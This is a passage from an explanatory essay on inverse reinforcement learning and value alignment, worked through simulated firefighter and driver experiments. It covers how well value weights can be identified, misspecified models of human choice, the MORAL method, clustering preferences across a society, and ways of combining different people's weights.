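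| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.94, 0.00, 0.06 | 99.0% |

The driver in the first row cares twice as much about time as about comfort and not at all about fuel. But someone reading the learned weights would think the driver cares almost equally about time and comfort, and a little about the environment.

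A driver who always takes the best route shows that it beat the alternatives, but not by how much. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), building on Ng and Russell's work, describes the consequence geometrically. Each alternative that the person turns down gives one inequality, which rules out the weights that would have favoured that alternative. The remaining weights form a region, and all of them explain the behaviour equally well. For the driver who preferred the highway to the city centre, the single inequality left every weight on efficiency below 0.73.

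Once the learner's weights enter this region, its routes match the driver's and the visit counts agree. The sum in the adjustment is then zero, so the weights stop changing. Their final values depend on their starting values. The published weights are averages over ten runs, so the weights from single runs may have been further apart than the table suggests.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to a correlation between values. They argue that because faster roads save fuel as well as time, the learner can shift weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing any route. This probably explains part of the error, but their cost table supports it only weakly. Per unit of distance, the table gives primary roads 12 for fuel and 14 for time, and tertiary roads 7 for fuel and 50 for time. Across the six road types, the correlation between fuel and time is only about 0.3.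 Distance may matter more, because a longer route does worse on every value. Even without any correlation, a limited choice of routes would leave a region of possible weights, which correlation stretches in one direction.

Wrong weights can still predict well if the options keep varying in the same way. Suppose one route saves a unit of fuel and a unit of time compared with another, but is one unit less comfortable. It scores 0.34 higher with the true weights in the first row and 0.19 higher with the learned weights, so the learner gets this pair right. If the route instead saves a unit of fuel but takes 0.2 units longer, it scores 0.13 lower with the true weights but 0.06 higher with the learned weights, so the learner gets the pair wrong. Such pairs seem to be uncommon among the random ones in the test.

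They could become common if the driver bought an electric car, which uses little energy in slow city traffic. A navigation system with the learned weights would then send the driver along slow streets to save energy, even though the driver doesn't care about saving it. The weights are good enough for predicting traffic in the same city with the same cars, but not for identifying what a person values.

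### How consistent is the person?

It is easier to infer the values of a firefighter who sometimes picks the second-best option than those of a driver who always picks the best one, because the share of times the firefighter picks the second-best option shows how close in value they consider the two. But the observer must know how noisy the person's choices are, which is described by a number $\beta$ that can be called the sharpness of choice. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the better option more reliably.

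Take two of the rescues from the simulated fire, assess-first, with discounted scores of (0.83, 0.12), and rescue-first, with (0.48, 0.74). With weight $w$ on professionalism, assess-first is better by $0.97w-0.62$, so a firefighter chooses it with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(0.97w-0.62)}}$$

Suppose an observer sees a firefighter choose assess-first 69% of the time. Solving for the weight gives

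$$w=\frac{0.62+0.80/\beta}{0.97}$$

where 0.80 is $\ln(0.69/0.31)$. The answer depends on the sharpness that the observer assumes:

| Assumed sharpness | Inferred weight on professionalism |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.68 |
| Extremely high | 0.64 |

A firefighter who chooses erratically would need a strong preference for professionalism to reach 69%, while one who chooses sharply would reach it with the two rescues nearly tied. Watching the same choice a million times would establish that rate precisely but still leave every weight between 0.64 and 1 possible. With only 100 choices, sampling error also makes the rate uncertain. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 78%, which at a sharpness of 5 means a weight between 0.72 and 0.90.

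Observing choices between a different pair of options helps more than observing the same choice again. The contain-first option scores (0.79, 0.39). A firefighter with a weight of 0.80 and a sharpness of 5 would choose it over rescue-first 71% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.72 and a sharpness of 10 would choose it 78% of the time. Two choice rates, one from each pair, are enough to determine both the weight and the sharpness. The learner in the fire experiment does something similar when it lets the weights sum to whatever fits best.

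This solution assumes that the person's sharpness is the same in every choice. Suppose the firefighter's true weight is 0.80, with a sharpness of 5 for the first pair and 10 for the second, perhaps because the second decision is more familiar. The second rate is then 86%. A learner that assumes a single sharpness will fit both rates perfectly, with a sharpness of about 18 and a weight of 0.69, so these two rates can't show that its estimates are wrong.

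### Rewards that explain too much

So far the learner has had the score tables and needed to find only the weights. Without tables, it would have to infer a separate reward for every action in every state, which raises a problem known since the field began. As Brown and colleagues recall, Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. No action is then better than any other, so this reward is consistent with anything a person does.

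Other rewards that fit the same behavior are harder to rule out. Suppose a firefighter receives 2 points for getting the equipment ready and loses 2 points whenever it stops being ready or the job ends. Without discounting, the points cancel out over any complete rescue, so they don't affect which actions are best. Potential shaping generalizes this by giving each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) explains that this leaves one free number per state when the expert chooses by the noisy rule. In a fire with 400 states, even a complete record of the expert's policy would leave 400 numbers undetermined.

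Fixed score tables remove nearly all this freedom. If the weights have to sum to one, the reward can no longer be zero everywhere, and it can be a shaped reward only if some weighting of the tables produces one. This is a large part of why the fire experiment could succeed with one demonstrator.

Learning the weights can still fail if the scores behave like shaping. Suppose proximity gave 1 point for each person brought out and nothing else, without discounting, and the firefighter always got all four people out. Proximity would then total 4 in every rescue, so a firefighter who cared deeply about it would act just like one who didn't care, and its weight couldn't be learned from any number of demonstrations. The actual table avoids this partly because it gives points for fighting the fire and takes them away for delays.

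### When nobody knows how the person decides

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. If the planner is unknown, that behaviour is compatible with every reward, because for any reward there is some planner that would produce it.

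Suppose a firefighter always picks rescue-first over assess-first. The firefighter might put a weight below 0.64 on professionalism and choose competently, or put a weight above 0.64 on it and reliably pick the worse option. The choice might also be a habit, in which case the weight could be anything. The last two explanations seem implausible, but the demonstrations alone don't rule them out, so inferring the weight requires some prior idea of how people decide.

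Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a combination of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any combination that fits the behaviour also generates it, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few extra lines of code are enough to turn the behaviour into a bad explanation, such as "this person wants nothing and just acts like this" or "this person wants to do exactly what they do", so these explanations are about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

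They also argue that a sensible explanation is usually more complex than the bad ones, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad each one was. This is the least certain part of the argument, and they call it a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. They admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that in a sufficiently strange language the sensible explanation would be the shortest.

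The problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. A simulated firefighter's planner and weights take only a few lines of code, so the sensible explanation is short here. The bad explanations are then short too, so the sensible one is at best tied with them for simplicity.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption about people, such as "a trained firefighter picks the better option more often than the worse one". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they cannot come from observation alone. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. They hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

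Assuming basic competence seems safe for trained people doing a familiar job, but it is little help in interpreting the actions of someone who panics. Asking the firefighter afterwards which rescue was right would add a different kind of evidence, but it would help only if the observer also assumed something about how people's answers relate to their values.

### When the model of choice is wrong

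In practice, researchers assume a model of how people choose and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong that model can be before the learned reward is also wrong. They assume unlimited data and consider whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

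| The learner assumes that the person | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | Tolerates no error in the model | Impossible even with the right model |
| Chooses noisily, as if all later choices will be optimal | Holds if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Holds if only the sharpness is wrong |
| Chooses noisily and expects to go on doing so (maximum entropy) | No simple condition | Holds if only the sharpness is wrong |

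The most encouraging result, in the second row, is that the observer can learn what is best in each state without knowing the exact pattern of a person's mistakes, as long as the best action is also the most frequent one. Learning how the person weighs the values requires more information, because the weights depend on how the person ranks the other options.

A wrong sharpness is tolerable in Skalse and Abate's analysis because they let the learned reward have any scale. A learner that assumes half the true sharpness can double both weights, which keeps their ratio correct. In the example where the weight moved from 0.80 to 0.72, the weights had to sum to one, so the wrong sharpness distorted their ratio. It is therefore safer to let the weights sum to anything during learning and rescale them afterwards.

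A wrong discount factor does more damage. Skalse and Abate show that, for nearly any natural model of choice, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong rules for how actions change the world is not guaranteed to find even the best policies. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They add that these results may not hold if the reward has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of known scores.

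In the simulated fire, the restriction doesn't help. A firefighter who weights the values equally but discounts later scores at 0.7 will pick rescue-first over assess-first. If a learner adds up the scores without discounting, it will attribute that choice to the firefighter's weights and infer a weight on professionalism below 0.21.

The 2022 results address only whether two rewards rank policies identically. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead use a distance between rewards, which is zero only if the rewards rank all policies the same way. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

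Close decisions are much better evidence about a person's weights than easy ones, because in easy decisions the inferred weight depends heavily on rare choices. Suppose a firefighter with a sharpness of 20 picks assess-first over rescue-first 99% of the time. The inferred weight on professionalism is 0.88. If the rate were 99.9%, the weight would be above 0.99. The two rates differ by nine choices in a thousand, which a few slips on the simulator's controls could explain. Near 69%, a change of one percentage point moves the weight by only about 0.01, even at a sharpness of 5.

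One response is to improve the model of human choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Some researchers have built in known human tendencies, such as impatience that is strongest for short delays. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves, which suggests that partial improvements are worth making. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A simulated fire with five actions may be about as narrow as a domain can get, but the person choosing among those actions is as complex as in any other domain.

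### More fires and more experts

Another response is to watch people in more varied situations. Rolland and colleagues study two experts who have the same reward but face different conditions, either because their actions have different effects or because they discount differently. Each expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state. Since the reward is the same, the two accounts of it must agree for every action in every state, and this gives a set of equations. The experts reveal the whole reward, up to an added constant, exactly when

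$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

Here $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. The rank is the number of unknowns that the equations determine. With 400 states and five actions, there are 2,000 equations for 800 unknowns, and they must determine 799 of them. The last cannot be determined because adding the same amount to every reward does not change behaviour.

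Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can reveal the full reward if some part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does. A firefighter may hate windy days, for example, but no action changes the wind, so the dislike never shows in a choice. This hardly matters for weighing values, because a dislike that affects all options equally doesn't favour any of them.

Another version covers weighted sums of known scores, and the weights are easier to identify when there are fewer scores. The two experts could be one firefighter in two different buildings, which is more realistic than two people with identical priorities. But both versions require the experts to follow the noisy rule with a known amount of noise, so neither resolves Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

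Variety also helps with people who choose without noise, like the drivers in the road experiment. The driver who took the highway has a weight on efficiency below 0.73. Suppose that on another trip the city route scores −1.5 on efficiency and −1.8 on sustainability, against −2.1 and −1.2 for the highway, and the same driver takes the city route. The weight must then be between 0.5 and 0.73. An observer who can design the trips could halve this range by choosing the next one so that the routes tie at a weight of 0.61. Five such trips after the first two would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

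Checking a weight takes fewer questions than finding it. Brown and colleagues prove that a person who can design the test environments needs only two to verify that a robot's behaviour fits the person's values across an infinite family of environments. The proof assumes the robot acts optimally for some reward. A brigade could use the same idea with trainees. If it wants them to give professionalism a weight between 0.6 and 0.7, it can set up one fire in which a cautious and a fast rescue score equally at a weight of 0.6, and another in which they score equally at 0.7. A consistent trainee whose weight is in that range will be cautious in the first fire and fast in the second.

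This test excludes the earlier firefighter who always picks the worse option, because that person would need a weight below 0.6 to be cautious in the first fire and above 0.7 to be fast in the second. The test can do this because the model doesn't allow negative weights. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that if the reward could be anything, more environments could not expose such a person, since the reward could be the exact opposite of the one the behaviour suggests. The firefighter who acts from habit can still pass, since a habit can produce any pattern of choices.

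## Learning from several people with different priorities

A single firefighter can face a conflict between professionalism and proximity. Two firefighters disagree when they want different courses of action. If they mean the same thing by each value and neither gives a value a negative weight, they can disagree only when the values conflict, because an option that is best on both values has the highest weighted total for everyone. But a conflict between values does not always cause disagreement, since a whole crew can resolve it the same way.

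What can be learned from several people's demonstrations depends on whether those people have the same priorities. Rolland and colleagues could combine two experts' behaviour to identify a reward because both experts had the same one. When people have opposed priorities, combining their demonstrations can produce a weighting that none of them holds.

Take a severe fire, with no equipment ready and little known about the building. These are the scores for a single step in the version of the simulation that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use in their paper on societies, with totals for a cautious firefighter (weights of 0.9 on professionalism and 0.1 on proximity), a fast one (0.3 and 0.7) and the average of the two (0.6 and 0.4):

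| Action | Prof. | Prox. | Cautious | Fast | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.40 |
| Contain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.38 | **0.56** |
| Suppress | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Assess | 1.0 | −0.5 | **0.85** | −0.05 | 0.40 |

Suppose a learner receives an equal number of choices from the cautious firefighter, who assesses, and the fast one, who evacuates, without being told who made which. If the learner assumes that one noisy chooser made them all, with weights that sum to one, it infers a weight on professionalism of about 0.59 with a sharpness of 1, and 0.60 with a sharpness of 5. The best action at those weights is to contain the fire, which neither firefighter did.

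The result is worse if the weights can have any sum. The pooled choices average 0.5 on professionalism and 0.25 on proximity, slightly lower than the 0.52 and 0.26 from picking among the five actions at random. The best fit then puts a weight of zero on both values, as it would for one person with no priorities, even though the choices came from two people with strong ones.

### MORAL: a separate reward for each demonstrator

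Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *MORAL* by running inverse reinforcement learning separately on each person's demonstrations to learn a reward for each demonstrator. They combine these rewards in a weighted sum, so the weights measure how much each demonstrator counts, rather than how much each value counts as in the simulated fire. The learned rewards have no labels such as "professionalism".

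To find the weights, the program starts with a wide range of possible weightings and trains a policy on their average. It then shows an expert two trajectories from that policy, and the expert picks the better one. Weightings that predict the expert's choice become more probable, and training continues with the new average. The program looks for pairs where either choice would rule out many of the remaining weightings.

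For any fixed weights that sum to one, Peschl and colleagues prove that the best policy under their training objective minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{KL}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big)$$

Here $p_i(\tau)$ is the probability that the model of demonstrator $i$ assigns to trajectory $\tau$, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from that model. The divergence is large if the policy often does things that the demonstrator would hardly ever do. The formula therefore favours behaviour that all the demonstrators would tolerate, like the table's example of containing the fire.

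One of the two test worlds simulates an emergency. An agent and six lost people are on a six-by-six grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner, and the agent has 75 steps. A hand-written reward gives the agent 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. The agent has to learn the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many as possible. A simulated expert then answers 25 questions comparing trajectories. It always prefers the trajectory that saves more people and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

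The resulting agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After ten answers, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time on the fire. Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns one reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people with 1,000 answers but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. It had no demonstrations and no good way to use the hand-written reward, so the extra answers only partly make the comparison fair.

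This emergency has only one demonstrator, so it involves no disagreement between people. In a larger world where an agent delivers packages, one demonstrator helps people and another cleans dirty tiles, but both avoid breaking vases. With 25 answers per run, MORAL found policies that closely matched most of the priorities Peschl and colleagues tried. They also tested a hostile judge that always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators' rewards discouraged breaking them and the judge could only change the balance between those rewards. This protection depends on every demonstrator being careful with vases.

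Honest but erratic judges are a bigger worry in practice. When Peschl and colleagues replaced one answer in ten with a random one, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely.

MORAL needs labelled demonstrations from each person and a separate reward for each. Its designers thought this might be infeasible with large amounts of real data, and suggested learning one reward for each type of behaviour instead. Later work also uses several rewards. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) cites MORAL and uses multi-objective reinforcement learning to adjust AI systems to different preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people and name the parts of the reward after values.

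### Groups that share a grounding

The method in the 2026 paper on societies assumes that everybody shares one grounding. It sorts people into groups, which the paper calls clusters, learns one set of weights per group, and then produces a policy for each. The program is given the maximum number of groups, but not the actual number.

It uses three measures, all between 0 and 1:

- **Coherence**, as before, is the share of value-by-value comparisons that the learned grounding gets right.
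- **Representativeness** is the average share of people's *overall* comparisons that their own group's weights get right. If $d_j$ is the share that the weights get wrong for person $j$, and there are $n$ people, it equals $1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j$.
- **Conciseness** is the share of trajectory pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. If groups A and B rank 5% of pairs differently, and group C differs from each of them on 30%, conciseness is 0.05.

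Giving every person a group of their own would make representativeness as high as possible, but many of the groups would be nearly identical, and conciseness would fall towards zero. The method looks for the most coherent grounding first. Given that grounding, it tries to minimise

$$\frac{1-\text{representativeness}}{1+\text{conciseness}}$$

This formula is far more sensitive to accuracy than to how distinct the groups are. Raising conciseness from 0.05 to 0.16 lowers the result by about a tenth, while raising representativeness from 0.92 to 0.97 lowers it by more than half.

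Learning begins with a fixed set of comparisons, which gives a first guess at the grounding and the groups. The program then repeats these steps:

1. A simulated firefighter acts in the fire, using the current policy for one of the groups.
2. Every 500 steps, the program picks pairs of trajectories from this experience and asks a random selection of people which serves each value better, and which they prefer overall.
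3. It moves each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers.
4. It adjusts the shared scores and each group's weights to fit the answers. If the scores for a value become less coherent than they have been, errors on that value count for more.
5. It merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
6. It improves the policy using the new scores.

A single neural network represents all the policies. It takes a set of weights as input, so feeding in a group's weights gives that group's policy.

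### Fifteen simulated firefighters

To create a society, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained policies with the true scores and kept five sets of weights, whose policies make up the convex part of the Pareto front. They created 15 simulated firefighters, three for each set of weights. Of each firefighter's 200 trajectories, 80% came from its own best policy with occasional random actions, and 20% came from acting entirely at random. They drew pairs of trajectories at random and used half the pairs for learning and half for testing.

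They compared the full method with two others. One is an earlier version of their own that learns only from the fixed comparisons. The other is PbMORL, an existing algorithm that also asks about new trajectories but does not look for groups, so they assigned each firefighter afterwards to the best of 15 evenly spaced sets of weights. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Representativeness | Conciseness | Worst loss from the groups' policies |
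|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Fixed comparisons only | 0.915 | 0.163 | 46.7 |

The last column gives the gap in weighted total between a method's best policy and the best possible policy, using the weights for which the method's policies do worst.

The full method did best on both accuracy and behaviour. It found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two, so it usually merged at least two of the five value systems. PbMORL most often used only two groups. The full method's policies were close to the true Pareto front, but only 47% were exactly on it. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

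### What would the wrong weights score?

Neither of the papers on the fire reports how well the wrong weights would do, for example if the program predicted a cautious firefighter's answers with a fast one's weights. Without that comparison, we can't judge whether a representativeness of 0.968 is strong evidence that the program found the right weights.

The conciseness figures partly answer this. At 0.049, the two most similar groups agree on about 95% of pairs, so if a firefighter's answers matched one group perfectly, the other group's weights would predict about 95% of them. The full method gets 3.2% of answers wrong, which is about two-thirds of the 4.9% of pairs on which its two closest groups disagree. Even with only the fixed comparisons, where conciseness was highest, the closest groups agree on about 84% of pairs.

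Conciseness describes only the closest pair of groups, so the most cautious and the fastest firefighters may disagree much more often. But PbMORL's results suggest that coarse weights can still predict most preferences. It typically merged five value systems into two groups and still predicted 92.2% of the answers. Likewise, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered the wrong weights for some of the simulated drivers in Shanghai, but those weights still predicted at least 95% of those drivers' preferences.

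Wrong weights do well because many comparisons are easy. If one rescue is better on both values, everyone prefers it, whatever their weights. Such cases are probably common in the test pairs because a fifth of the trajectories are random. About 32% of randomly drawn pairs therefore compare a random trajectory with a mostly competent one, and the competent one will usually be better on both values.

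Researchers could fix this by testing each person's answers against every group's weights and reporting accuracy separately for the pairs on which the groups disagree. If two groups disagree on 5% of pairs, a program that always mistakes one group for the other scores 95% overall but 0% on those pairs.

With real people, the gain from recognising different priorities can also be small. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reproduced 80.7% of the Swiss train travellers' choices with one set of weights for everybody and 84.5% with a separate set for each of three groups.

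### Why good predictions led to bad policies

PbMORL and the version with fixed comparisons predicted the firefighters' answers almost equally well, at 92.2% and 91.5%, but the policies from fixed comparisons performed very badly. An efficient rescue takes about ten steps and no step scores more than 1, so the best possible total is at most about 10. To fall 46.7 points short of that, a firefighter must score −1, the score for pointless actions and for incapacitation, on well over half of the 50 steps.

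Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that scores learned from a fixed set of comparisons may be inaccurate in situations the set doesn't cover. Training a policy on these scores makes the problem worse, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including anything the learner has scored too highly. Suppose the learner gives evacuating an empty building a score of 0.1 instead of −1, because few of its trajectories showed repeated evacuations of an empty building. A policy trained on those scores could finish the rescue and then keep evacuating the empty building until time runs out, gaining 0.1 at every step. The mistake would hardly affect accuracy on the test pairs, because they come from the same source as the training pairs.

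Asking people about new trajectories can correct this. Once the policy starts repeating the pointless action, the program shows people trajectories that contain it. People prefer the alternatives, so the action's score falls. This is a strong reason to keep asking questions while a policy is learning.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using *new* trajectories, because the full method also uses far more comparisons. The fixed set has 100 training comparisons per firefighter for each value, or 1,500 in total, while the full method collects about 1.3 million. A fairer test would give the fixed version the same number of comparisons or limit the full method to a few thousand.

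### The driving experiment

In the second experiment, a car must reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). This is a different simulation from the Shanghai road network. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created 28 agents, two for each of 14 sets of weights.

The results were weaker. Representativeness was 0.908 for the full method, 0.890 for PbMORL and 0.771 for fixed comparisons. The full method sorted the 14 value systems into four to six groups. PbMORL used more groups without predicting better. Its policies were about as good as the full method's, and slightly better on some measures.

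The learned meanings were also less accurate. The full method's coherence was 0.886 for achievement and 0.883 for safety, but only 0.748 for comfort. Guessing would get about half the comparisons right. The program predicted more than 90% of overall preferences even though it had learned the meaning of comfort poorly. A weight of 0.3 on comfort in this experiment is therefore partly a weight on something else, and a reader could not tell this from representativeness alone.

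### Who chooses between the groups?

The method for societies only produces one policy per group, which is enough for some purposes. For example, a training simulator can compare each recruit with the closest group. But a crew at a real fire can't follow a cautious policy and a fast one at the same time, so someone has to choose between them.

In MORAL, the person who answers the questions makes that choice, and Peschl and colleagues say this stage requires a single expert. The demonstrators determine the options, and the expert decides how much each demonstrator counts. In a fire brigade, the expert could be the chief. This is reasonable if the chief already has the authority to set priorities and is accountable for them. It is much less reasonable if whoever happens to be available settles a dispute for everybody by answering 25 questions.

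The alternative is to combine people's weights with a formula, and averaging them is the obvious choice. It has a good mathematical argument behind it. If person $j$ has weights $w_j$ and a policy has value totals $V$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j\cdot V=\bar w\cdot V$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of everyone's weights. The policy that is best under the average weights is therefore the one with the highest average score across people. No other policy can be better for everybody, since its average would then be higher.

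Averaging can also produce a sensible compromise. In the severe fire, containing the fire scores highest under the average weights. It scores 0.74 for the cautious firefighter and 0.38 for the fast one, while a coin toss between their favourite actions would give them expected scores of 0.475 and 0.325. Both do better with the compromise, even though nobody holds the average weights. And if people's inferred weights differ only because the estimates are noisy, averaging removes some of the noise.

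But averaging doesn't always lead to a compromise. The three invented policies described earlier scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the last being a quick check before going in. If six officers put 0.9 on professionalism and four put 0.1 on it, the average is 0.58, so the brigade checks everything before going in. That policy is worth 9 to each of the six and 1 to each of the four, while the quick check would be worth 4 to everyone. Averaging amounts to majority rule here, since the brigade would go in at once every time if two of the six changed sides.

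It also requires one person's scores to be comparable with another's. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that learning a single value system for a society from individual ones would require "a cardinal representation", meaning numbers that show how much better one option is, not only which is better. One convention for making scores comparable is to have each person's weights sum to one. MORAL instead divides each demonstrator's reward by the total earned by a policy that imitates that demonstrator. Neither convention shows that a point matters as much to one person as to another.

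Averaging is also only one of several formulas. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that can be tuned anywhere between maximum utility and maximum fairness. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose five officers have weights on professionalism of 0.05, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and face the severe fire:

| How to combine the weights | Result | Best action |
|---|---|---|
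| Minimise the total distance to everyone's weight (the median) | 0.80 | Assess |
| Take the average | 0.69 | Contain |
| Minimise the largest distance to anyone's weight (the midpoint of the extremes) | 0.475 | Evacuate |

The median does not depend on how far the lone officer is from the rest, while the midpoint lets that officer overrule the other four. The data cannot show which formula is right, because choosing between them means deciding how much a minority should count.

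Averaging is easiest to defend when people's weights are close together and their scores are comparable. When a group has two distinct camps, it is better to show the decision-makers each camp's policy and any workable compromise, with each camp's scores for all of them. The decision-makers can then see which camp a decision favours, which a single average weight hides.

Someone must decide whose weights to include before applying any formula. The simulated societies consist entirely of firefighters, or of agents driving cars. Residents and pedestrians appear in the scores, but they make no comparisons and belong to no group. A brigade could reasonably leave residents out when it teaches its own standards to recruits. Leaving them out would be harder to justify if the brigade used the weights to decide how much danger residents should face while a crew assesses the building.

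## Whether synthetic experts can stand in for real ones

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002, but those firefighters were synthetic experts, as were the drivers in Shanghai. They were programs that computed what to do from scores and weights written by their designers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say "it is still unclear as to how far our results can be generalised" to real-world data, and that experiments with real data on sequences of decisions are still to be done. The Swiss train travellers were real people, but each of their choices was a single decision between two connections. Osman and colleagues have not yet tried their training system on trainees, though they hope to with the Catalan Fire Brigade.

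The two groups disagree about how hard real evidence will be to get. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conjecture that recordings of people acting on their values are relatively easy to obtain. Osman and colleagues think such data are scarce in firefighting, and an older study supports them. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco rode along on a few fire calls for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), but soon decided that serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on call.

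### Four sources of expert data

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A program optimising scores its designers wrote | Whether a method recovers weights that somebody already knows | Whether any person chooses that way |
| A language model playing a person | Whether a method copes with varied answers and with reasons given in words | What real people would answer, and how often |
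| A real expert in a simulator | What that person does in a situation the researchers control | The person's true weights, and whether they would do the same at a real fire |
| Records of real operations | What people did when lives were at stake | What they believed and which options they saw |

Real operations are the only source with real stakes, but their records are hard to interpret. Suppose a log shows that a crew waited four minutes before entering a burning building. They may have been assessing the building, waiting for a hose or following an order, and nobody can rerun the fire with the hose already in place to find out which.

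A language model seems to be a cheap source of human-like data. It can compare thousands of rescues, explain every answer, and play either a cautious officer or a fast one. Researchers can therefore use it to pilot a study, to find out which questions are ambiguous or whether their learner still works when two officers mean different things by "professionalism".

A prompted model is much weaker as evidence about values. If the prompt states the officer's priorities, the researchers still don't know whether the model's choices follow them, so they lack the known answer that makes a program useful. If the prompt states no priorities, the weights the model gives to competing values are as hidden as a person's, and they don't belong to any real person. The model also relies on what people have written, and some of what fire commanders know may never have been written down. One officer told Klein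 and colleagues that a "sixth sense" had made him order his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed.

A language model could also agree with people about which option is better and still give the wrong weights. Suppose an officer picks assess-first over rescue-first 60% of the time, and a model playing that officer picks it 80% of the time. With a sharpness of 5, the officer's choices imply a weight on professionalism of 0.72 and the model's imply 0.92. Before relying on the model, a brigade would need to have real officers judge some of the same pairs, including close ones, and compare the choice rates as well as the majority answers.

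Osman and colleagues suggest smaller roles for language models, such as explaining to trainees how their decisions reflect different priorities. They think generative AI could also help write training scenarios, provided experienced professionals review the ethical tensions in them.

### What a known answer is good for

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose how much their synthetic Shanghai drivers weighted each value, so they could see that the learned weights were often wrong even when the learner reproduced the routes perfectly. With real drivers, whose weights are unknown, the same result would have looked like a complete success.

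Knowing a synthetic expert's true weights also helps to trace errors. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced the designers' score tables with learned ones in the fire experiment, the inferred weights became slightly less accurate, so the extra error must have come from the learned tables. If the same method misjudged a real firefighter, the error could come from the tables, the model of how the firefighter chooses or the small number of rescues, and nobody would know how large it was.

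A synthetic expert can also enter the same burning room thousands of times, with one condition changed each time, without anyone getting hurt. Researchers can even vary the strength of a human failing, which they couldn't do with a real firefighter. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) made a simulated person more and more short-sighted and measured how this changed the inferred reward.

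### From the simulation to the fire ground

The argument for using these methods on real firefighters has three premises:

1. The algorithm recovers the weights of a program that chooses by known weights.
2. Real experts choose as the program does, apart from noise.
3. Real experts' reasons lie within the listed values.

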